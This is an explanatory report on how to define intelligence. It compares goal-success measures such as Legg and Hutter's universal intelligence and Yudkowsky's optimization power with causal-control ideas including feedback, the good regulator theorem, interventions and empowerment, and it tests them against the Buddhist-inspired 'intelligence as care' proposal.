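# Is intelligence best defined as goal-directed control of causal processes?

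## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists, dictionary editors and computer scientists have proposed many, and a common idea among people who build machines is that an intelligent system acts on earlier events to bring about the outcomes it aims for. On this view, the more reliably a system does this across different circumstances, the more intelligent it is.

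*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different view, "intelligence as care", where care means, roughly, concern for closing the gap between how things are and how they would best be. Its five authors include Thomas Doctor, a scholar of Buddhism, and Michael Levin, a biologist. Their model is the Bodhisattva, the figure in Mahāyāna Buddhism who vows to work for the good of all sentient beings. They contrast their view, though only "to some extent", with one that puts control "first and foremost", on which intelligence is "the ability to control causal chains" so as to reach "predefined goals". Their own proposal instead highlights "an element of spontaneity".

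The contrast is milder than it first looks, because Doctor and colleagues also start from a goal-directed definition, on which all intelligent systems show some competency in reaching a goal despite changing circumstances. They present care as a refinement of that definition. So the dispute is about two qualifiers, "first and foremost" and "predefined". The questions are whether intelligence consists in control or control is only one of the things intelligent systems do, and whether the goal has to exist before the activity starts.

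### A thermostat

A wall thermostat is about the simplest machine that has all the parts of the control view, and writers on the subject often use it as an example. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and does nothing in between. It senses the temperature and controls whether the furnace runs, based on a setting that somebody in the house chose.

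In this report, a *goal* is a state or an ordering of outcomes towards which a system's behaviour is organised, whether or not the system represents it. A thermostat's goal is a room near the set temperature. A *causal process* is a sequence of events in which changing an earlier one changes the later ones. For example, a switch closes, the furnace burns and the air warms. *Control* means bringing a variable to a chosen value, or keeping it there, by acting on its causes despite disturbances. It always refers to something the system does, not to people's oversight of a machine. A heater on a timer warms a room but doesn't control its temperature, because the room goes cold if someone opens a window, whereas a thermostat responds by keeping the furnace running for longer.

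McCarthy's own house shows how control is lost when one part of a system fails. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether one of the two thermostats "mistakenly believed" that something was too cold. In fact, a valve had stuck, so the command to stop the hot water had no effect. The sensing was fine and the goal was unchanged, but the causal process was broken. The system also couldn't detect the failure. McCarthy wrote that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report the failures and adapt to them.

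An *agent* is a system that senses, acts, and is usefully described as pursuing goals. People disagree about what counts as useful. McCarthy credited the thermostat with three beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK). He admitted that he did this partly to provoke, and that the intellectual benefit was modest, since anyone can understand a thermostat without it. But he saw an advantage in being able to describe all thermostats the same way, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. The philosopher John Searle thought the idea comic. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he called it his favourite in "the literature of exaggerated claims" for the computer.

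If intelligence is a matter of degree, it is hard to see how a thermostat could have none at all. Doctor and colleagues trace intelligence back to the control loops of microbes and think we should ask "what kind" and "how much" instead of "is it intelligent?" Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, accepts that almost anything one can think of is intelligent to some extent.

Others place the thermostat below the threshold for agency. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) appeals to the intuition, which it attributes to most people, that a thermostat is not a true agent because it cannot evaluate alternatives and "merely reacts". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets minimum conditions for agenthood. The thermostat gets partial credit for sensing the effect of its own switching, but it fails because it only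 compares the current temperature with its setpoint. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) ranks systems on a ladder, with the thermostat near the bottom and, higher up, a robot taxi that compares routes on an internal model before choosing one.

These last three verdicts are about agency and don't necessarily settle anything about intelligence. But *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is very nearly how the control view defines intelligence. The paper adds that nobody yet understands well how agency and intelligence are related, or knows whether either requires the other.

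Abel and colleagues adopt an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Their main argument is that each condition depends on a prior, arbitrary choice by the observer. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° can be described as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing these goals as silly requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful.

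The definition of control gives at least part of an answer, since one can open the window and see that only the working thermostat, not the stuck one, changes its output. Abel and colleagues could reply that somebody still has to decide which disturbances to try and which changes in output count as adaptation, and that seems right. But two observers who agree on those choices should get the same result from opening the window.

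### What a definition is for

People disagree about whether a thermostat is intelligent partly because they want different things from a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) contrasts a chemist who discovers the definition of gold with a lexicographer who works out the definition of "cool". If "intelligence" is like "cool", its definition reports how people use the word, and a thermostat probably isn't intelligent because hardly anyone would call it that.

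The chemist investigates the stuff itself, looking for a natural kind, which is a class of things that belong together because of what they are, whatever people call them. This sort of inquiry can overrule ordinary usage. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) retells the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example of "fish", which once included whales and seals until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept. If biologists found that bacteria, brains and thermostats shared a mechanism that explained what all of them do, they might reasonably class them together even if ordinary speakers objected. Doctor and colleagues have a similar aim when they ask what all cognitive agents, even the simplest, have in common.

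A definition may also serve a purpose, such as measuring systems or designing them. Carnap called one version of this *explication*, in which one keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "working definition", which sets the objective of a research project and need not match the dictionary. Doctor and colleagues also want their definition to serve a purpose, since they offer the Bodhisattva's vow as a practical design principle. Their proposal therefore has to meet two standards, and it could meet one without meeting the other.

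Carnap held that we should ask whether an explication is more satisfactory than its rivals, and that it makes no good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. The "best" in "best defined" has to be read in this way. His four requirements for an explication were similarity to the concept people already have, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang and Chen both apply these requirements to intelligence. The rest of this report uses tests adapted from Carnap's list.

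- **Fit with clear cases.** An ordinary adult has to come out intelligent and a rock should not. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple and obviously about something else. Borderline cases like the thermostat don't count against anybody.
- **Precision.** Two people who apply the definition should reach the same verdict, or the same score. Wang warns against leaning on words like "mind" or "consciousness", which need defining just as badly. Formulas help only so far: the axioms of probability are exact, and people still argue about how to apply them.
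- **Explanatory use.** A definition should account for things nobody wrote into it, such as why learning or memory tends to come along with intelligence.
- **Guidance for building.** It should tell an engineer which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out.

The last two tests divide what Carnap called fruitfulness, because a concept might explain animals well but be no help to an engineer. Simplicity only breaks ties. The tests can also conflict, and Wang concedes that how to weight them is subjective.

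"Intelligence" may also turn out to name two concepts, as Carnap concluded "probability" does. He thought that people arguing over that word had in mind either the degree to which evidence confirms a claim or the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. If "intelligence" is similar, control and care could each be a good definition of a different concept.

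### What 71 definitions mention

For usage, the handiest evidence is a list that two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, put together. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 71 informal definitions from dictionaries and other collective sources, from psychologists, and from their own field. Sorted by their wording, they come out like this:

| Source of the definition | Number | Name a goal, end or purpose | Name learning or adaptation |
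|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other collective sources | 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 5 | 8 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 71 | 15 | 28 |

The figure in the last column rises to about 35 if we include paraphrases such as "profit from experience" or "getting better over time". Only four of the definitions clearly mention both goals and learning.

So the goal-centred definition is largely an AI researchers' definition, and "the ability to learn" is closer to what most people mean by the word. The evidence for this is weak, because dictionaries copy from one another, the list is nearly twenty years old, and Wang mentions a 2018 survey that found hundreds of definitions. Counting words also misses goals that are only implied. Several entries mention solving problems, and it is hard to have a problem without wanting something.

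Legg and Hutter's formula measures an agent by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They go further and argue that learning and adapting are already implicit in it, because an agent needs those capacities to succeed in so many environments. That may be true, but it makes learning a means to success, and some of the people on their list disagree. Wang's entry defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources and doesn't mention a goal. Another AI researcher, H. Nakashima, defined it in 1999 as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment, and added that the criteria of properness "are not predefined". That is close to the complaint Doctor and colleagues made 23 years later, but it doesn't draw on Buddhism.

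None of the 71 definitions uses the word "control" or "cause". Merriam-Webster's comes closest, with applying knowledge "to manipulate one's environment". The causal wording comes from Doctor and colleagues, who describe the view without attributing it to anyone. That wording still fairly describes what achieving a goal usually takes, but the standard definitions don't supply the details, so anyone defending the control view has to work them out.

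### Whether anyone needs a definition

Many researchers think trying to define intelligence is a waste of time. Vastola reports a version of the argument from a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the inventors of the diffusion models that generate images. The Wright brothers went from short hops in 1903 to flights of many miles by 1905 without needing to define flying. People could quibble about whether the machine "really" flew, but it stayed up longer each year. Likewise, we don't need a definition of intelligence to see that AI systems are improving. Wang adds, in the sceptics' favour, that many scientific concepts got good definitions only once the research had matured.

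All of this seems correct as far as it goes. Research doesn't have to wait for a definition, and it would be silly to deny that a system has improved merely because nobody can define the word. (Vastola notes that this was Sohl-Dickstein's actual target, and that he had no quarrel with attempts at a definition as such.)

Wang replies that researchers who claim to be doing AI have a working definition whether they state it or not. Their choice of goal and the test they use to measure progress reveal it. If they leave it unstated, they may find halfway through a project that some design decisions rest on one idea of intelligence and some on another, and no technical fix will reconcile them.

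The Wrights could do without a definition of flying because everybody already agreed on what to measure: how far the machine went and how long it stayed in the air. The analogy also fails to account for the fact that people still dispute what to measure for intelligence. Suppose an engineer makes a system hit a fixed target more often without widening the narrow range of things it responds to. On the control view, the system has plainly become more intelligent. Doctor and colleagues tie the degree of intelligence to how much a system can care about, and by that measure its intelligence may hardly have changed.

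## Intelligence as success in reaching goals

The most developed versions of the goal view would give that engineer only a little credit. Hitting one target more often raises a system's score slightly, but most of the score comes from reaching many different goals in many different circumstances. To make an older idea exact, Legg and Hutter (2007) put this into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*, and a year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed measuring success in bits.

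### The same end by different means

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, thought that reaching the same end by varying means was a sign of a mind. A ball rolling down a hill stops if it hits a wall, but a person walking down to a village goes around it. The walker passes James's test by changing route to reach the same destination.

McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter list from a 2004 essay, is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes advantages such as height, which helps a person reach the top shelf, and money, which helps a person get a house. But McCarthy never had a rule for which computations count. *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes his admission that nobody could yet say in general which "computational procedures we want to call intelligent".

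Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards), adopted McCarthy's definition but saw that it didn't explain how to tell whether something has a goal. According to Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, his answer was that a system seeks a goal if we understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanism. In an interview that AIhub published, Sutton also suggested stating the goal as reward. Anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is then intelligent "almost by definition".

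### Why performance

The best reason to define intelligence as success in reaching goals is that the definition applies to very different things, almost any of which can do better or worse at something. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it can't be applied to a fly or a chess program. Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in a post called *What is Intelligence?*, quotes the AI researcher James Albus, who wanted a definition to cover everything from an insect to an Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

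Muehlhauser also likes that we can measure performance from outside, without settling whether a system is conscious or whether it found its answer by insight or by brute force. People usually want to know about performance, for example whether an AI can replace a human worker or improve itself without help. He thinks consciousness may matter too, but that we already have a word for it.

Ordinary usage gives some support to defining intelligence as success in reaching goals. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, argues that his definition should give slightly more weight to task success, partly because that is closer to how we use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

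The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that a machine could pass behavioural tests without any real intelligence, perhaps by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their breadth requirement also makes such a table impractically large. Even if the world can send only two possible signals, a table that covers a hundred exchanges needs more than 10^30 entries. The objection still works in principle, and anyone who is sure that such a table would be unintelligent has a reason to reject every purely behavioural definition.

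### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter start with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, which could describe a thermostat, the possible perceptions are "cold" with a reward of 0.0, "warm" with 1.0 and "hot" with 0.3.

The agent's policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Both rules can be stated without saying what the agent is made of.

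V is the total reward that an agent can expect to collect in an environment. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a time limit, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own built-in time preference, and one whose rewards shrink quickly favours agents that learn quickly.

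Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could describe, even random ones, since a program can specify the odds of a coin toss. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more. They measure simplicity by K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit of K halves the weight, so an environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)).

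The universal intelligence of a policy is then its value in each environment, times the weight of that environment, added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

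Suppose only two environments existed, with K = 2 and K = 5. (Real ones would need much longer programs.) Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32.

| Policy | Reward where K = 2 | Reward where K = 5 | Weighted sum | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.225 + 0.00625 | 0.231 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.125 + 0.03125 | 0.156 |

B collects more reward in total, 1.5 against 1.1, and performs perfectly in the more complex environment. A still scores well above B because the simple environment counts eight times as much. This weighting isn't necessarily unfair to B, since a complex environment needn't be difficult. Legg and Hutter describe one with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

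The real formula gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random.

The crude learner also has weaknesses. In one of their games, the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but the agent must remember its last move to learn this. In another game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for nothing and then earn eight times as much on the way down. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs the slide.

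These games are the best evidence that the definition explains something. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include memory or planning, yet agents that have them score higher. A definition that listed memory and planning as parts of intelligence couldn't show that they help an agent succeed.

The formula does less well on the clearest case of intelligence, an ordinary human adult. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score well compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses and the formula covers every computable environment. People should manage the very simple environments, which carry the most weight, so their score is probably respectable, though nobody has measured it.

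### Optimization power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) measures a system's success by its own preferences. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, then counts those that rank at least as high as the one it got. Dividing that count by the total number of outcomes gives the chance of doing at least as well by accident, if every outcome is equally likely. Optimization power is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that chance.

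Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system gets the fourth best. The chance of doing at least that well at random is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and 256 is 2⁸, so the system has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Getting the very best outcome would take 10 bits, and reaching the top half takes only one. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw odds soon become unmanageable. One chance in a trillion is about 40 bits, and he points out that it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

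Treating the outcomes as "equally likely" is a choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes it explicit by adding a default distribution, which describes what we expect to happen if nobody acts or if somebody takes some standard action. If the default distribution gives a 50% chance of getting one of the best four outcomes, the same result is worth 1 bit instead of 8.

Bits also don't measure difficulty very well. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compares two tasks that each require outputting ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same. In the second, they must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Only two strings solve the first task, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings solve the second, so it takes fewer bits, even though it is harder.

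Yudkowsky replied that it is obviously harder to *us*. We see at once that a short program will print ten million zeros, but a searcher who could only try random strings and hear "right" or "wrong" would find producing the zeros harder. That seems a good defence of bits as a measure of how small a target the system hit. It also implies that a measure of intelligence needs something more. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in an arbitrary domain, and defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

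"Cross-domain" is there to exclude the specialist. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a person can watch both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. *General intelligence* (2025) adds the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A phone call in the middle of the night might have left Lee too tired to play well, but AlphaGo could plan only in legal Go moves and could never have learned about telephones or sleep. A more general system has many more ways to bring about the same win. (This also shows why breadth is not always welcome.)

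The definition includes efficiency because brute force can also achieve many bits of optimization. Drawing outcomes at random takes about 256 draws, on average, to hit one of the best four in 1,024. With about a million draws, the same mindless procedure reaches 20 bits. Muehlhauser imagines two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, one of which needs far more resources. The agent that uses fewer resources seems to be "optimizing more intelligently", so he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

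### Nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but distinguish a definition of intelligence from a test of it. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

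The reply is fair, but anyone who wants to measure a real machine still has to use an approximation. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, a simpler relative of their measure, already works this way. It asks people to continue sequences like "a, d, g, j", whose difficulty is rated by a computable measure of complexity. The results have looked sensible, but the test covers only pattern-spotting, where nothing the person does changes what comes next.

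A deeper problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", that runs it. Switching machines can add at most a constant to K, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. That constant matters little for a trillion-digit string, but it can change the ranking of the policies in the table above. Suppose a different reference machine swaps the two complexities, so that the first environment has K = 5 and the second K = 2. A's score falls to 0.078 and B's rises to 0.266, which makes B more intelligent than A. Each K has changed by only three bits, and a real translation program would be much longer than that.

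Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one reference machine. Hutter pressed the objection himself in a 2015 paper with Jan Leike. The formula is therefore precise only once people have agreed on a reference machine, and Legg and Hutter go too far when they call the measure free of subjective criteria. Still, two people who agree on one will in principle give any policy the same score, which they couldn't expect from most of the 71 informal definitions.

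### Who supplies the reward

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from the environment, so the agent doesn't determine what counts as success. They chose this design for practical reasons. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude anything that doesn't understand language, including dogs and cats. Rewards can convey a goal without language, as when trainers use food to teach animals.

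The arrangement fits Doctor and colleagues' phrase "predefined goals" fairly well. The environment determines which outcomes are rewarded before the agent acts, although the agent still has to find out which ones they are. Legg and Hutter concede that, in animal tests, this mixes up the ability to solve a task with the ability to work out what the task is. The arrangement also assumes that the agent wants the reward. A cat that is indifferent to treats will seem unintelligent in a test that uses them as rewards, even if it is good at working out how to escape from the house.

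They reply that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This reply works against the idea of an agent with no goals, but it doesn't help with the cat, which has goals and visibly pursues them.

Yudkowsky's measure handles the cat better because it uses the system's own ranking of outcomes, but that ranking can be hard to find out. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization if we could simply say that some mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's rule is to attribute a goal to a system only if doing so improves our predictions more than it complicates our description of the system. For example, we gain nothing by saying that a coin "wants" to land heads if we can just say that it always does.

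### Luck and money

Success can also be an accident. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. Any sensible player will say yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner will shoot, without warning, anyone who says yes to that one. A player who isn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive.

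Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in choosing the actions we would expect to succeed. Their formula reflects this, since V averages over everything that might happen and Υ covers all the environments. An environment with a gunman on the thirteenth round takes a longer program to describe than the same game without one, so it normally carries less weight. Yudkowsky's measure can deal with luck through repetition, because an 8-bit result will happen by chance once in 256 attempts, but four in a row only about once in four billion.

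Money is a harder case. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* describes a scenario in which Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The writer could then achieve many more goals, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent. A reader of Yudkowsky's post gave a similar example, in which the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can then bring about things that Einstein can't, only because he knows the password.

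Dividing by resources is supposed to fix this, but there is no obvious way to combine money, energy, time and memory into a single number. *SEQ RERUN Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of Yudkowsky's next post, proposes dividing instead by the amount of optimization that went into making the system. That would be a good answer to the giant table of replies, but the amount of optimization is no easier to measure. A reader commenting on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, argues that what counts as a resource depends on the agent's ultimate goal, and that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. Resources used for one intermediate goal are no longer available for the others, but the agent has no other use for them beyond its ultimate goal.

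Legg and Hutter reject the division. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They seem to be right about how people use the word. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, focuses on a different kind of efficiency, how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is harder to dismiss.

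Their formula also handles the ten billion dollars without the division. It scores a policy, a way of choosing actions, by trying it out in every environment. The money is part of one environment, not the policy, so receiving it doesn't change the score. The password is part of the policy, since the village idiot now knows something new, but it helps only in the very few environments that contain that bank account.

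Computing power is different, because a faster processor may let a machine carry out a better policy. By Legg and Hutter's definition, the machine is then more intelligent, even if its designers had no new ideas and just bought more chips. Legg and Hutter accept this. They think that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

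## What control of a causal process means

Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every agent scores perfectly without controlling anything. This doesn't affect the ranking, since all agents get the same credit, but it shows that a system can achieve its goal without causing the outcome. The causal wording of the control view excludes such cases because it requires the system's own actions to produce the outcome. Anyone who defends that wording has to explain how we could check whether a system's actions produced an outcome, and what a system needs to produce outcomes reliably.

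### Feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a paper that people sometimes cite as the beginning of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They wanted to explain behaviour by its purpose, which many scientists thought disreputable. If a dog runs to its bowl to eat, the eating seems to explain the running, but the eating hasn't happened yet. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in Ernst von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition".

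With negative feedback, a system can pursue a goal without a future event causing its present actions. It measures the gap between the present state and the goal, then acts to shrink it. When a thermostat turns on a furnace, the causes are a setting that somebody chose earlier and the current temperature of the room, not the warm room that results. Von Glasersfeld makes the same point about a person looking for lost car keys, who relies on past experience and not on the future event of finding them.

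The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this made talk of purpose superfluous, since ordinary causes explained everything. He seems right that feedback adds no new kind of cause. But a description in terms of goals can still predict things that a list of movements can't. A rat that has learned the way through a maze to some food will swim to the food if someone floods the maze. A record of how it moved its legs on dry land wouldn't lead anyone to expect that.

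Feedback also works with little information. A thermostat can make up for an open window, a cold night or a departing guest without distinguishing between them. It needs only a temperature reading and a furnace that raises the temperature when switched on. This raises the question of whether better controllers need more information.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that proves much less than its title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, implies. Taken literally, the title would mean that nothing can control a system well without some kind of knowledge of it.

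Suppose a regulator detects the weather and sets a furnace to high or low. The high setting brings the room to 20° on cold days, and the low setting does so on mild days. Conant and Ashby count regulation as good if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which is a measure of how much the outcome varies. By this standard, a regulator that always chooses high on cold days and low on mild days is perfect, because the room is always at 20°. Conant and Ashby call a rule like this, which pairs each kind of weather with a response, a model.

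But as Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem shows only that some best regulator gives a fixed response to each state of the system. That rule could be trivial. In a house so well insulated that the low setting always gives 20°, the best rule is to choose low every day, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from that rule. The outcome needn't be desirable either, since a room temperature that stays at 5° all winter also has zero entropy.

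The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) explains that it applies only to regulators that aren't needlessly complex. A regulator that tossed a coin to choose between two equally good responses would regulate just as well, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it. The paper also proves a new theorem that every good regulator has a model, but the result holds only because the model can be trivial. The new theorem can therefore include the many simple artificial agents that manage their tasks with no apparent model inside.

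*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the slogan that regulation requires an internal model, and it credits a thermostat with a model of room temperature. But a thermostat has only a reading of the temperature, which alone wouldn't allow anyone to predict how the room's temperature will change when the furnace comes on.

### Setting a variable from outside

We can use a barometer to predict a storm but not to prevent one. Suppose that over 100 days the needle reads low on 40, and storms follow on 28 of those. Two more storms come on the other 60 days. The chance of a storm after a low reading is then 28/40, or 70%. If somebody pushed the needle to low every morning, storms would still come on 30 days in 100, because moving the needle doesn't affect the weather.

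Pushing the needle is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside, so that what follows shows its effects and not mere correlation. Richens and Everitt write the two chances differently:

P(storm | low) = 0.7, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.3

Unlike a barometer, which can't change the weather however well it predicts it, a heater is a means of control because switching it on by hand warms the room.

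Correlations can also hide control that exists. Suppose a good thermostat keeps a room at 20° all winter. The records will show that the furnace ran most on the coldest days and that the room temperature hardly changed. Someone who looked only at these records might conclude that the furnace has no effect on the room, and perhaps that it causes cold weather. The better the thermostat works, the more misleading the records become. Turning the furnace off for an hour would show that it heats the room.

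Checking for control therefore takes two experiments. If we force the furnace on, the room should get warmer, and if we open a window, the furnace should run for longer. A heater on a timer warms the room but doesn't run for longer when a window is open, so it fails the second test. A warning light wired to a thermometer responds to the temperature but doesn't change it, so it fails the first.

### Control over one's own actions

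In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) applies similar reasoning to the link between a goal and an action, which comes earlier in the causal chain. He thinks free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. A system has causal control if its beliefs, goals and intentions make the difference to its actions.

List explains this with two counterfactuals. Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes made the difference if she wouldn't have raised her arm without it, and if she would still have raised her arm in other similar circumstances where she had that intention.

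List accepts that a pattern of firing neurons implements the intention, but he thinks a precise description of that pattern is too fine-grained to identify what controls the arm. If a few neurons had fired differently, the voter would probably still have intended to vote yes, and her arm would still have gone up. The exact pattern therefore fails the first counterfactual, which the intention passes. List applies the same test to AI systems. In his view, a system has causal control if its actions vary systematically with its goals and its representations of the world, and if these explain the actions better than the steps of the algorithm do.

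Which explanation is better may depend on who is asking. An engineer fixing a bug usually needs the algorithm, while a user may need to know what the system was trying to do. List replies that a good explanation is evidence of a real capacity, just as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence of gravity. That seems fair, but it doesn't help much when both explanations work about equally well.

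List's causal control also extends only as far as the action. The control view requires a link from goal to action and another from action to outcome. In McCarthy's overheated house, the first link was intact, but the stuck valve had broken the link from action to temperature.

### Counting the outcomes within reach

Some researchers measure how strong the second link is. They call the measure *empowerment*, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. In effect, they treat the world as a telephone line. The agent "sends" an action and "receives" a sensor reading some time later, and empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the line could carry:

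E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action or sequence of actions, S is the later reading, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, which is how much we learn about one, on average, from finding out the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose A.

The actions have to be interventions. When people open umbrellas because the sky has darkened, open umbrellas and rain go together, but the people don't control the rain. If they opened their umbrellas at random, the connection would disappear.

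When every action has a single definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a large open grid can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. In two steps it can reach 13 cells, counting its starting cell, the 4 next to it and the 8 at a distance of two. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, as north-then-east and east-then-north do.

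| Where the robot is | Moves | Two-step sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of the grid | 5 | 25 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Corridor (left, right, stay) | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Walled into one cell | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 bits |

Empowerment depends on what the robot can sense as much as on how it can move. If the robot on the open grid could detect only its column, it would have 5 possible readings and its empowerment would fall to 2.32 bits, the same as in the corridor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting which parts of the future the agent "seeks to control". This selection is the closest thing to a goal in the measure, since no variable in the equation represents one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and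 Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes the same about its own version.

Salge and colleagues intended empowerment not to depend on a particular goal. Their example is a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Having options is useful for many goals, so we can value it before we know which goal we'll have. But for the same reason, empowerment doesn't measure how well an agent reaches its goals. A robot on the open grid has 3.70 bits of empowerment whether it walks straight to its charger, wanders about or never moves. Even a robot programmed to always go north has 3.70 bits, because the calculation assumes that the agent can choose any action.

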